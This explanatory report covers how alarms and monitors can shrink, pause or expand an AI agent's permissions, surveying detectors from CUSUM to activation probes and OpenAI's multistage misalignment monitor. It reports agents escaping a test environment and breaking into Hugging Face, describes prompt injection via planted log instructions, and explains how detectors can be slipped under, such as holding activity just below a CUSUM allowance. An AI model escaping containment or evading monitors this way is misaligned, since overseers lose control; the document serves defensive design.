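# Crisis Detection as a Trigger for Changing an AI Agent's Authorization

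## What crisis-triggered authorization is

In crisis-triggered authorization, an alarm changes what an AI agent may do. A monitoring system watches the agent, the systems it works on, or both. When the monitor reports a crisis, a rule or a person cuts the agent's permissions, pauses the agent, or gives it emergency permissions. When the crisis ends, the agent returns to its ordinary permissions. The method combines two older branches of computer security: access control, which governs who may do what to which resource, and the detection of attacks and faults.

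An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on other systems. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes a cycle in which the agent keeps an internal state, observes its environment through inputs and tool results, forms an intention, and issues an action that the host system permits or denies. Authorization is the set of rules for that decision, specifying which actions an agent may take, on which resources, within which limits and with whose approval.

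Suppose an AI agent operates a company's cloud servers, the rented machines that run its website and databases. Its normal authority lets it read logs (records of what each machine does) and restart a service that has hung. Occasionally, the company also wants it to change firewall rules, which determine what network traffic gets in, or restore a database from a backup. These two actions are outside the agent's normal authority but within its authority ceiling, the most it may ever do, which the company fixes in advance. The agent's effective authority is what it may do at a given moment. This is usually the same as its normal authority, but it can be narrower, or broader up to the ceiling. Deleting the backups is above the ceiling, so the agent may not do it even during an alarm.

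Companies do not usually treat their human staff this way. An engineer often holds the firewall password all year. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, explains that broad standing permissions are tolerable for people because professional judgment, supervision and the risk of losing their jobs hold employees back from actions that the computer would allow. An agent has no career to lose, and a company cannot count on it to notice exceptional circumstances. Its permissions therefore have to provide more of the restraint, and fixed permissions are a poor substitute for judgment about circumstances.

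### An anomaly is not yet a crisis

An anomaly is an observation that departs from an expected pattern, whether or not anything is wrong. Suppose the server agent normally restarts three services in a night, and one night it restarts forty. Someone may have hijacked it, or the engineers may have released a security patch that evening that required every machine to restart. If it was the patch, forty restarts would be correct, and the usual three would have been a sign of a problem.

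Agents produce more of these puzzles than ordinary software does, because they change their methods as they work. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for supervising agents while they run, holds that most such adaptations are benign, though the same behavior can also be a sign of compromise. It therefore compares an agent with a baseline for the goal it is pursuing, so that a patching night would look odd only if it differed from other patching nights. This removes some innocent anomalies but does not measure how much harm the remaining ones would do. *MI9* still adjusts an agent's access rights when it detects anomalies, and softens the consequences with four grades of containment.

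*ICBAC* (2026), an access-control scheme for supply chains, is a smaller example. A model flags a participant whose behavior looks anomalous, and from then on that participant's requests wait in a queue until a team of administrators approves them. Delaying the requests seems more appropriate than refusing them outright, because an anomaly doesn't prove wrongdoing.

In this report, a crisis is a state in which leaving the agent's normal authority unchanged would probably cause serious harm. This is narrower than the everyday meaning because it depends on what the agent can do. *AC4E* (Chen, Chang and Jia, 2012), which presents an access-control model for systems such as medical devices and power grids, defines an emergency as an unstable state of the system, whatever the cause. A failed cooling unit in a server room may well be an emergency under that definition, but it is a crisis here only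 if the agent managing the servers would make things worse by restarting them, or if it needs a permission it lacks.

A crisis can also occur without an anomaly. A hijacked server agent could keep reading logs at its usual pace while copying the passwords that poorly written programs had recorded in them, and every count of its actions would look normal.

### Where the crisis lies

Suppose the company's dashboard shows that a third of the requests to its payment service are failing. The dashboard would look the same in all three of these cases. The agent may be causing the failures by restarting the payment service every two minutes, because it followed an instruction that an attacker planted in a log file. The cloud provider may have lost a data center while the agent is behaving correctly. Or the program that collects the figures may have broken, and customers are paying without trouble.

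A crisis in the agent means compromise or misbehavior. Shi and colleagues note that an agent is usually checked once, at login, which binds a fixed set of privileges to its identity, and that it keeps those privileges when its reasoning goes wrong. An agent with permission to read email can use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. Wang and colleagues describe a trading agent that is cleared for small retail trades and gradually moves up to multi-million-dollar ones without exceeding its original permissions.

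Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that fixed permissions must fail. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary computer program and to delete the system's root directory if, and only if, that program eventually stops. Anyone who could certify in advance whether this agent is safe could also tell whether the program stops, which no general procedure can do (this is the halting problem). The proof is sound, but it only shows a limit on predicting what an agent will do. A component that refuses the deletion when the agent requests it doesn't need to predict anything. The email case is the better argument because the permissions allow the dangerous action.

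A crisis in the environment can justify reducing an agent's authority even if the agent has not changed and is not faulty. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested and approved under certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and the quality of market data. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions. The test results are still accurate for the original conditions, but they no longer support letting the agent trade alone. It might be limited to smaller positions, trades that a human approves, or recommendations only.

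The last place a crisis can occur is in the controls, when the monitor has stopped or the service that checks permissions does not respond. This is the easiest kind of crisis to overlook because a stopped monitor raises no alarms, and neither does a working one when nothing is wrong. Designers have to treat silence as a sign of failure, for instance by having the monitor regularly send a message confirming that it is running. They also have to decide what happens to requests while the controls are down. A fail-closed system refuses actions when the component that should check them is unavailable, so a refusal is not evidence that the agent misbehaved.

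Finding the location of a crisis matters because the right remedy depends on it. Revoking the restart permission is the obvious response to a hijacked agent, but it may be the worst response if the provider has lost a data center. In that case the company needs to restore the payment database somewhere else, and the agent may be the quickest way to do it. A crisis can also have more than one location, as when an intruder disables the monitor before attacking the agent.

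### Contraction and expansion

A contraction reduces the agent's effective authority, as when the server agent loses its restart permission and keeps only its access to the logs. An expansion increases that authority, as when the agent gains the power to change firewall rules for an hour. Some changes do both, and Shajari, whose formal model orders states of authority by how permissive they are, treats those as sideways moves.

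An emergency response can grant access or restrict it. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) discusses buildings in which an emergency system controls the locks. In a fire, the system can open the main entrance so that residents can get out and firefighters can get in. If an intruder is inside, it can lock areas down to stop him escaping. An attacker who fakes a fire can therefore walk in through the open entrance, while faking an intrusion may trap residents but doesn't let him in.

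Granting an agent authority and taking it away need different standards of proof because a mistaken grant can be harder to undo. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) states that a person can review and reverse a wrongly blocked operation, but nobody can recall stolen data or a fraudulent payment that has settled. Weak evidence may therefore justify taking authority away, provided the interruption itself does little damage, while granting authority requires strong evidence.

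Much of the early research on emergencies was about expanding access. Gupta, Mukherjee and their co-authors proposed Criticality-Aware Access Control for "smart spaces", which are surroundings fitted with sensors and computers. A critical event automatically changes the access policies, and a parameter called criticality measures how urgently someone must deal with the event. *A Fault-Tolerant Emergency-Aware Access Control Scheme for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2012) goes further by having the system assign emergency roles to particular people without waiting for them to ask, with a hospital as the test case. Break-glass access, by contrast, is an emergency override that a person invokes and others review afterwards.

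### From signal to return

The hijacked-agent version of the payment-service case illustrates every step of the chain. The chain starts with signals, which here are the rate of failed requests and the record of the agent's tool calls. A detector, which may be a rule, a statistical test or another model, turns these signals into an alarm or a score. This case needs only a crude rule that raises an alarm when the agent restarts the same service more than ten times in an hour. Chen and colleagues' model has a detection phase, in which a component monitors the system's status and surroundings for emergencies, but they assume that the component detects every emergency reliably and identifies its type accurately. Few real monitors are nearly that good, and the detector's errors affect every later step.

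The trigger connects the detector's output to a change in the agent's authority. For example, a restart alarm might trigger a rule that withdraws the agent's restart permission and calls the engineer on duty. The company has to settle beforehand who decides whether to make the change after an alarm. If software decides, the change happens within a second but is based on one crude rule. The engineer may be asleep when the alarm goes off, but can check whether anyone shipped a patch that evening.

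Then the agent's effective authority changes, in this case to reading logs. The change is recorded in a database, but it does nothing until an enforcement point, the component that permits or refuses an action just before it takes effect, looks it up. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted; somebody has to stop it at the service carrying it out. For example, if the agent's twelfth restart is already running, withdrawing the permission prevents only later restarts.

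An agent's authorization needs to be checked again before each sensitive step, because a system that never rechecks will honor permissions that no longer exist. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) presents scripted tests in which an agent's authority lapsed or changed before a final operation, through revocation, expiry, a policy change or failure of the authorization service, among other causes. A system with static permissions refused none of the 112 operations, while one that rechecked the current authorization at each sensitive step refused all of them. With rechecking, legitimate recovery work still succeeded in all 16 cases where the authority remained valid. The tests ran locally, so they don't show how quickly a revocation would spread across a large distributed system.

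The last step is the return to normal. In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, the system revokes temporary roles when the emergency ends or when their time runs out, depending on the case, and a final phase evaluates the response to improve the next one. A contraction of permissions also needs an exit condition. If the server agent regained its restart permission as soon as the restarts stopped, it would regain it immediately, because losing the permission is what stopped them. Designers therefore often use hysteresis, a stricter condition for leaving a restricted state than for avoiding it. The company might require an hour without problems and an engineer's approval.

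### How permissions came to move

For decades, the standard model of access control was the access matrix, a table with users down the side, resources along the top, and the permitted operations in each cell. A right in the table holds until somebody removes it, whether or not the user is active and whatever is happening around them. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu proposed a more flexible approach. Under usage control, the system can keep making decisions during access and can revoke access partway through. Use can change a user's attributes, as when each download reduces a prepaid balance. A decision can also depend on conditions that belong to neither the user nor the resource. One of their examples is the system's security status ("normal, high alert, under attack"), so the model already included a basic form of crisis trigger.

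Park and Sandhu treat such conditions as outside the direct control of individual users. That is reasonable for a person reading an e-book, but the server agent can increase a machine's load or fill a log with errors, and so help produce the status that determines its own permissions.

Usage control allows authorization to change with circumstances but doesn't specify whether access should tighten or loosen. Risk-adaptive access control, a concept from American defense and intelligence work, weighs security risk against operational need. McGraw (2009), in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a set of slides from the US National Security Agency, asks whether accomplishing the mission matters more than preserving the security controls on information. The concept paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* describes a procedure for deciding this. For each request, the system estimates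 the security risk and compares it with what policy accepts. If the risk is too high, the system checks whether policy lets operational need override it, and then whether this requester's need is great enough. Troops under heavy fire might receive information that they could not have had the day before. A cyberattack on the organization, according to the paper, "could tighten or loosen access rules". The paper lists the calculation of meaningful and consistent risk figures among the unsolved problems, and puts full implementation in 2016 or later.

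Zero-trust architecture is the version that organizations adopted, at least in part. It assumes that an attacker is already inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organizations to grant access one session at a time, under policies that can take account of reported attacks. Organizations then reconsider access during a session when, for example, they detect anomalous activity. A policy engine makes the decision, a policy administrator carries it out by opening or closing the connection, and an enforcement point stands in front of the resource. Work on usage control had deliberately left such mechanisms to implementers.

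Permissions that change with circumstances were familiar before AI agents, and Shajari does not claim they are new. He adds an explicit record of the evidence that justifies an agent's current authority, so that when a market crash or a failed control undermines that evidence, the authority based on it shrinks too. He has tested this only in controlled scenarios with a simulated trading agent.

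## Signals and algorithms that detect a crisis

One of the simplest detectors is the rule that raises an alarm when the server agent restarts one service more than ten times in an hour. It counts the restarts in the record of tool calls, compares the count with the limit, and outputs yes or no. Most other detectors produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which that score raises an alarm. The families of detectors differ mainly in the standard they apply, which may be a written limit, the agent's own past behavior, or a collection of examples.

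### Fixed rules and canaries

A fixed rule works well when somebody can name the dangerous action in advance. For example, a rule that fires when the agent tries to delete a backup takes almost no compute to run, and the engineer on duty knows immediately why it fired. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. An agent could destroy the same backups by overwriting them with empty files, and the deletion rule would not fire.

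The right numerical limit for a rule also differs from agent to agent. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections. It suggests measuring the emails a customer-support agent sends, the commands a coding agent runs, and the volume of database queries a data-analysis agent makes.

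A canary is a decoy that only an intruder would touch, such as a fake password or the record of a customer who doesn't exist. The detector is a rule that raises an alarm when anyone uses the decoy. Canaries can catch the hijacked agent that quietly copies passwords out of the logs. If the company has left a fake password in those logs, the alarm goes off when the thief tries it on the database. The alarm comes after the theft, and only if the thief tries the fake password. If the logs contain one fake password and nine real ones, a thief who tries a single password at random has a 90% chance of avoiding the fake.

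Decoys need more careful placement around agents than around human staff. An employee has no reason to open a decoy file of old administrator passwords, but an agent investigating why a service failed may read every file in the folder. The alarm should therefore go off only when someone uses one of the passwords. An agent that can't finish its task might still try any password it has found, which would be a false alarm about an intruder, but the company would want to know about it.

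### Statistical baselines

A statistical baseline replaces the written limit with a description of normal behavior. The company measures something during ordinary work, such as the number of tool calls per minute, and computes its average m and its standard deviation s, which is roughly how far a typical minute lies from the average. A new minute with x calls then scores z = (x − m)/s. If the server agent averages 20 calls a minute with a standard deviation of just under 7, a limit three standard deviations above the average is about 40 calls. A minute with 32 calls scores below 2, which is fairly ordinary.

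Normal levels also change with the time of day and the day of the week. A support agent may be far busier on Monday morning than on Sunday night, so a fixed limit high enough for Monday is too loose for Sunday. AWS recommends a service that sets a range around the expected value and adjusts it as normal usage varies. AWS suggests starting with the rate of requests to other programs, the volume of data the agent reads, how often it makes decisions, and its error rate.

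An adjustable band can also adjust to an attack. If a hijacked agent sends out slightly more data each day, the band rises too, and the leak becomes part of normal usage. A baseline that the company recorded during an intrusion includes the attack in normal usage from the start. As a partial remedy, AWS proposes also scoring the quality of the agent's work, including whether it used the expected tools and completed its task. A sudden drop in those scores may reveal a problem while the counts still look normal.

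### Change-point tests

Five slightly busy minutes in a row are stranger than one, but a limit on single minutes ignores the run. A change-point test adds up evidence over time to detect a lasting shift. The best-known example is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for quality control in factories. It keeps a running total S, starting from zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

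Here x_t is the number of tool calls in minute t, m is the baseline, and k is the allowed excess over the baseline in any one minute. The total S_t rises when the excess is above k and falls when it is below k, but it never drops below zero, so a quiet night cannot offset a later rise and hide it. The test raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose an agent's baseline is 20 calls a minute, the allowance is 5, and the alarm triggers when the running total passes 30. If the agent's rate rises to 32 calls a minute and stays there, each minute adds 32 − 20 − 5 = 7 to the total. The total reaches 35 in the fifth minute and triggers the alarm. A limit of 40 calls in a single minute would never trigger at this rate.

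The delay depends on the size of the rise. A jump to 60 calls a minute adds 35 to the total and raises the alarm in the first minute, whereas a rise to 26 adds only 1 a minute and takes 31 minutes. The total stays at zero if the agent never exceeds 25 calls a minute, so an attacker who knows the settings can keep the agent at 25 indefinitely without raising the alarm. A smaller k would detect some of these smaller rises, and a smaller h would shorten the delay, but either change would cause more false alarms from ordinary fluctuations. A common choice for k is half the rise the company wants to catch quickly.

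CUSUM is worse than a simple limit at detecting short bursts. One minute with 45 calls breaks the limit of 40 but brings the CUSUM total only to 20, and four normal minutes return it to zero. Both tests take little computation, so a company can run them together. It can also run a mirror-image CUSUM that adds m − k − x_t each minute, to detect an agent that is making unusually few calls. With the same settings, a complete stop adds 15 a minute and raises an alarm in the third minute.

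These calculations don't show why the rate changed, and the activity on the night of the security patch would probably set off a CUSUM test too. A person or another system has to examine what the agent was doing to determine whether the change was harmful.

### Models that judge a sequence of actions

A language model can monitor an agent by reading the transcript of its work, including the task, the tool calls and their results, and often the agent's written reasoning. It returns a verdict or a severity rating. Unlike a count of tool calls, this method can distinguish reading ten log files from reading ten salary files. It can also catch sequences in which each step is harmless by itself, such as opening a file of customer records, compressing it, and then connecting to an unfamiliar address.

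OpenAI has used a monitor of this type on the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions on a task. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations, at most roughly one in ten thousand, set off moderate alerts, and many of those came from employees testing the system.

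OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and found others. This result is encouraging, but the test is limited because it leaves out any episode that both the employees and the monitor missed. The monitor reviewed actions after the agent had taken them, so its findings could lead the company to withdraw a permission before the agent's next action but could not stop the action under review.

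A judge takes a lot of compute because a second large model has to read most of what the first one wrote. Simpler sequence detectors count how often an agent repeats the same call, or record which tool usually follows which and flag unusual transitions. They suit an agent stuck in a loop, but give a much weaker signal when an agent does the wrong thing once while calling its tools in the usual order.

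### Classifiers that read internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers known as activations. These are intermediate results, and they can carry information that never appears in the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the usual form, logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the list h by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

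p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Developers fit the weights w to examples that people have labeled, such as transcripts with and without an attempt to steal data. Running the probe takes very little computation because the model has already computed the activations, so scoring every token (a word or part of a word) is practical. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model through another firm's service usually lacks.

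Training examples are also the main source of failure. If all the examples of theft mention passwords, the probe may learn to detect mentions of passwords instead of theft. It would then flag an agent that is helping a customer reset a password and miss the theft of medical files. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* compares probes with asking a language model to do the monitoring. It recommends combining the two, which it calls prompted probing, when enough computing power is available. Prompted probing needs less training data and generalizes well to new cases.

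### OpenAI's multistage monitor

Accurate detectors take too much computation to run on everything, so a common design first screens with a lighter detector that makes more mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies this design to chat conversations, using a light classifier on every exchange and a more accurate one only on those the first flags. Because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal, the first classifier can flag generously without annoying users. Together with updated models and other improvements, this design cut computing overhead by a factor of 5.4 compared with an earlier system of similar robustness.

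Screening saves computing power by limiting how much activity gets a full investigation. Suppose, for illustration, that screening uses 1% as much computing power as the agent, and that a full investigation uses twice as much as the activity it examines. Investigating everything would add 200% to the agent's computing use. If the screen flags a tenth of the activity, screening everything and investigating only that tenth would add 1% + (0.1 × 200%), or 21%.

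OpenAI introduced a monitor of this kind for its own agents in the summer of 2026, after agents running one of its research models escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not have its monitors for misaligned behavior switched on in the evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

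OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a new monitoring system in which activation classifiers run at every token the model produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and expensive than the last. The investigators go through everything the model did, including its tool calls and whatever reasoning they can see, and look for break-ins, stolen data, destructive actions and efforts to get around safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a concern, and staff then decide whether to pause the activity.

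In a sequence of detectors, later stages never receive what the first one misses. If the first stage catches 95% of dangerous episodes and the investigators recognize 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and better investigators cannot raise that above 95%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) numbers the stages from Layer 0, the activation probes, to Layer 3, an automated investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. This sample would recover only about one in twenty missed episodes, but it lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes are missing.

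NDTV Profit reports that by October, the most advanced training runs and the traffic of OpenAI's internal coding agents skipped the probes and went directly to a model that reviews the transcript. It attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, presumably meaning that they flagged too much of this traffic to be useful. The model reviews the coding agents' transcripts at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up memory. An agent can do a lot in a long turn, and OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes.

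The later stages use larger models and collect more evidence. An investigating agent can read transcripts from earlier in the task and run code in an isolated environment. Diario TI adds that, for sensitive work, the last stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. The logs record which connections took place, so they provide a check on what the agent and its tools reported in the transcript.

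OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded behavior from the July incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result, and OpenAI had strengthened the monitors in response to the same incident, so it knew what they needed to catch. A case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model used requests to the internet's address system to get out of a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

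### How well the signals separate good runs from bad

OpenAI's figures don't show which signals the detection relies on. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares several signals on the same set of runs, in which a small open model served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The final state of the database determined whether the agent had succeeded. The paper focuses on silent failures, in which the agent leaves the task unfinished but doesn't crash and answers politely.

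Their main detector combines two of the families above. It reads internal activity but uses a statistical baseline in place of a trained probe, so it needs no examples of failure. Just before each step, it records the agent's activations h. From successful runs alone, it computes the average μ and standard deviation σ of each of the d numbers in the list. The score for step t is the overall distance from normal:

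z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d

The double bars mean that the detector squares the standardized differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Dividing by √d keeps scores comparable between models with lists of different lengths. Each run gets the score of its most abnormal step. The threshold is set to flag a chosen share of good runs, 10% in the main results.

The study reports its results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In plain words, this is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect detector scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5. These are the results on 660 runs, of which 64 were successful:

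| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of internal activity from normal | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.670 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Unusual order of tools | 0.619 |
| Distance of the text from normal | 0.551 |
| Language model as judge | 0.433 |

Internal activity is the best signal, but step count is surprisingly close. On the airline tasks, internal activity scores 0.783 and step count 0.769. The gap comes from the shop tasks, where step count drops to 0.585. The comparisons that Naagarajan and Streif specified in advance were with transcript length and text, and internal activity clearly beat both. A company without access to a model's internals might still get useful information from counting steps, if it checks the signal separately on each type of task.

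The judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures, so the researchers scored it by the probability it gave to that verdict, but it still did no better than chance. They attribute this to missing information, since a successful run and a failed one can end with the same polite handover to a human, and only the database shows the difference. They tested only one judge, with one prompt and no access to the database. The result is a reason to be cautious about judges that read only transcripts, and it supports OpenAI's decision to check network logs as well.

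Different signals also caught different failures. In a smaller set of 144 failed runs, the internal and text signals both flagged 62 and both missed 36. The internal signal alone flagged another 18, including an order change in which the agent had invented the order number but the request looked normal. The text signal alone flagged another 28, including short handovers with distinctive wording. However, the text signal was fragile. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer, although the agent was the same.

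It is less certain how well this result applies to crises, because most of the failures were omissions. Only 66 of 596 included an action that put the goal out of reach, and an agent that gives up on a refund is inconvenient but seldom dangerous. Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that subtle harmful actions may need other signals. When they excluded runs in which a tool had reported an error, leaving the failures with the fewest outward signs, the AUROC for internal activity was only 0.624.

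### When the baseline goes stale

Every baseline describes an agent at a particular time, and companies change their agents often. Naagarajan and Streif tested a mild change by switching an agent from always choosing the most probable next word to choosing with some randomness. On the airline tasks, the detector scored 0.818 on the original agent. On the changed agent, it scored 0.793 with the old baseline and 0.814 with a baseline rebuilt from the changed agent's successful runs.

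The drop is small, but the change was also small because the model stayed the same. The researchers say the baseline is no longer valid when the agent changes. Sometimes it can't be applied at all, because the small Llama model in the study produces 4,096 numbers at each step and the Mistral model produces 5,120.

AUROC may also understate the practical damage because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but many more good runs would cross the old threshold and trigger false alarms. A company that updates its agent therefore has to recheck the threshold as well as the ranking.

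Rebuilding the baseline takes few examples if the agent usually succeeds. With only 3 successful runs, the internal signal still reached 0.803, compared with 0.842 using all 21 in that test. Its score did not drop when 30% of the runs selected as successful had actually failed, because most steps in a failed run are normal. Successful runs are harder to collect from an agent that often fails. Another model succeeded in only 3 of 50 airline runs, and the researchers estimate that it would need about a thousand runs to produce 64 successes. Until a new agent has built up a record, the company has no valid baseline for it, which is a good reason to start it with less authority.

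### Detecting a crisis in the environment

All of these detectors can miss a crisis that develops around an agent that is behaving normally. Shajari's trading agent may trade during a crash exactly as it did in testing, with tool calls at the usual rate and activations that may look normal. The agent's behavior no longer suits the market, so the detector has to measure the market.

The same algorithms can do this with different inputs. CUSUM works as well on the share of failed payments as on tool calls, and a fixed rule can fire when prices are more than a few seconds old. But while a behavioral detector compares the agent with its own past, an environmental one should compare present conditions with those in the agent's tests. If the tests covered daily price swings of up to 3%, a 5% swing is outside the tested range, even if such swings have been common that month.

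This makes a baseline that adjusts to recent data a poor choice. After two turbulent weeks, its normal band would widen to include turbulence and the alarm would stop, even though nobody had learned whether the agent trades safely in turbulence. A company can update a behavioral baseline by recording more good runs, but it needs new tests to extend the tested range.

The range also has to cover combinations of conditions. If the owners tested the agent in volatile markets with many buyers and in calm markets with few, a volatile market with few buyers, which is roughly what a crash looks like, would pass separate checks on volatility and number of buyers even though no test had covered it. The number of combinations grows quickly, and nobody will have thought to measure some of the conditions that matter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can put a model in every possible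 environment, so the company tests its models in more limited settings, and that how well those tests carry over to unfamiliar situations is still a central research question.

Environmental measurements should come from sources that the agent can't influence, and preferably from more than one. If the dashboard shows failed payments while the bank's records show money arriving as usual, the dashboard is probably broken. If both show failures, the company can compare when the failures and the agent's restarts began. Failures that began before the restarts suggest that the agent is responding to an outage, perhaps correctly, by making 32 tool calls a minute instead of its usual 20. Failures that began just after the first restart suggest that the agent caused them.

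## How far an alarm can be trusted

The probability that an alarm reflects a real crisis depends on how often the detector raises an alarm during a crisis, how often it does so when nothing is wrong, and how rare crises are. Test results show only the first two. If crises are rare enough, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Precision and the base rate

A detector can raise an alarm when there is no crisis (a false positive) or miss a real crisis (a false negative). The false-positive rate F is the share of cases without a crisis that set off an alarm. The detection rate D is the share of real crises that set off an alarm, so the false-negative rate is 1 − D. The base rate b is the share of all examined cases that are real crises. Precision is the share of alarms that are set off by real crises.

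Bayes' rule gives the precision from the other numbers. Out of all cases, a share bD are crises that set off an alarm, and a share (1 − b)F are harmless cases that set one off anyway. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives:

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them contains a crisis. Its detector catches 95% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. The 9,999 harmless sessions produce about 100 false alarms a day, while the crisis produces 0.95 real alarms on average. The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is therefore 0.95 / 100.94, or about 0.9%.

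Even a detection rate of 100% would raise precision to only 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall to 0.95 a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, or roughly a hundredth of the original rate.

The alarm is still informative. Before it sounds, the odds that a session contains a crisis are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by D/F, which is 95 here, raising them to about 1 to 105. The same detector's alarms would be more trustworthy if crises were more common. For example, if attackers had compromised one session in a hundred, about half the alarms would be real.

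When this detector raises no alarm, the chance of a crisis is about 1 in 198,000. That chance is low mostly because crises are rare, and it was already only 1 in 10,000 before the detector ran.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to programs that search a network's records for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 audit records a day, and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If ten records count as one event, the detector examines 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

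Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-positive rate, 58% of alarms would be real. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits how useful an intrusion detector can be.

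He also drew on research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. He expected a security officer to start ignoring every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. He acknowledged that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. If he was right, a false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next real one, in addition to taking time to check.

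Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. All the anomaly detectors he reviewed were among the worst, while some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to meeting the requirement.

His scenario assumed both the base rate and the unit of ten records. An intruder who poses as an employee for a week leaves far more than ten records, which gives a detector more evidence. The unit matters just as much for agents. In the example above, a false-positive rate of 1% per session produces 100 false alarms a day, but if each session contains 100 tool calls, a rate of 1% per call produces 10,000.

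### Setting the threshold by workload

Naagarajan and Streif made a similar calculation for a version of their agent-failure detector that combines internal activity, text and tool errors. In their tests, about 98% of its alarms were correct, but this was easy to achieve because 144 of the 165 runs had failed. They then estimated precision at failure rates closer to those of a working system:

| Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% of runs fail |
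|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 58% | 38% | 10% |

The stricter threshold halves the false alarms and loses few detections. Nine in ten of its alarms are still false when 1% of runs fail, and crises are presumably much rarer than ordinary failures. If one session in 10,000 involved a crisis, and the detector caught crises as often as it caught failures, the looser threshold would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 0.06% of its alarms would be correct.

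Naagarajan and Streif advise choosing the threshold by the number of alerts the team can handle and ignoring the precision on the test data. If the company's engineers can investigate 20 alarms a day, the false-positive rate across its 10,000 daily sessions can be at most about 0.2%, and the company has to accept whatever detection rate that threshold gives. They also recommend using the scores to rank runs for human review. The engineers could then start with the day's most suspicious sessions and continue until they run out of time.

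Such low rates are hard to verify. The precision estimates rely on only 21 successful runs, so a single run is almost 5% of the sample, and the data can't show whether the detector would work at 0.2%. As a rule of thumb, if n harmless cases produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that a detector meets the 0.0095% target, the company would therefore need about 32,000 harmless sessions in a row without a false alarm. That is just over three days of its traffic, but somebody would have to confirm that all those sessions were harmless.

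### When a doubtful alarm justifies action

When an alarm calls a person, the workload it creates is a sensible guide to how sensitive it should be. If the alarm changes the agent's permissions automatically, the company should also compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed crisis.

Let p be the probability of a crisis, given the alarm and everything else the company knows. Acting when there is no crisis costs C_wrong, and failing to act during a crisis costs C_omit. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_wrong, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_omit. Acting is cheaper when the expected cost of acting is below that of doing nothing, which rearranges to:

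p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_omit)

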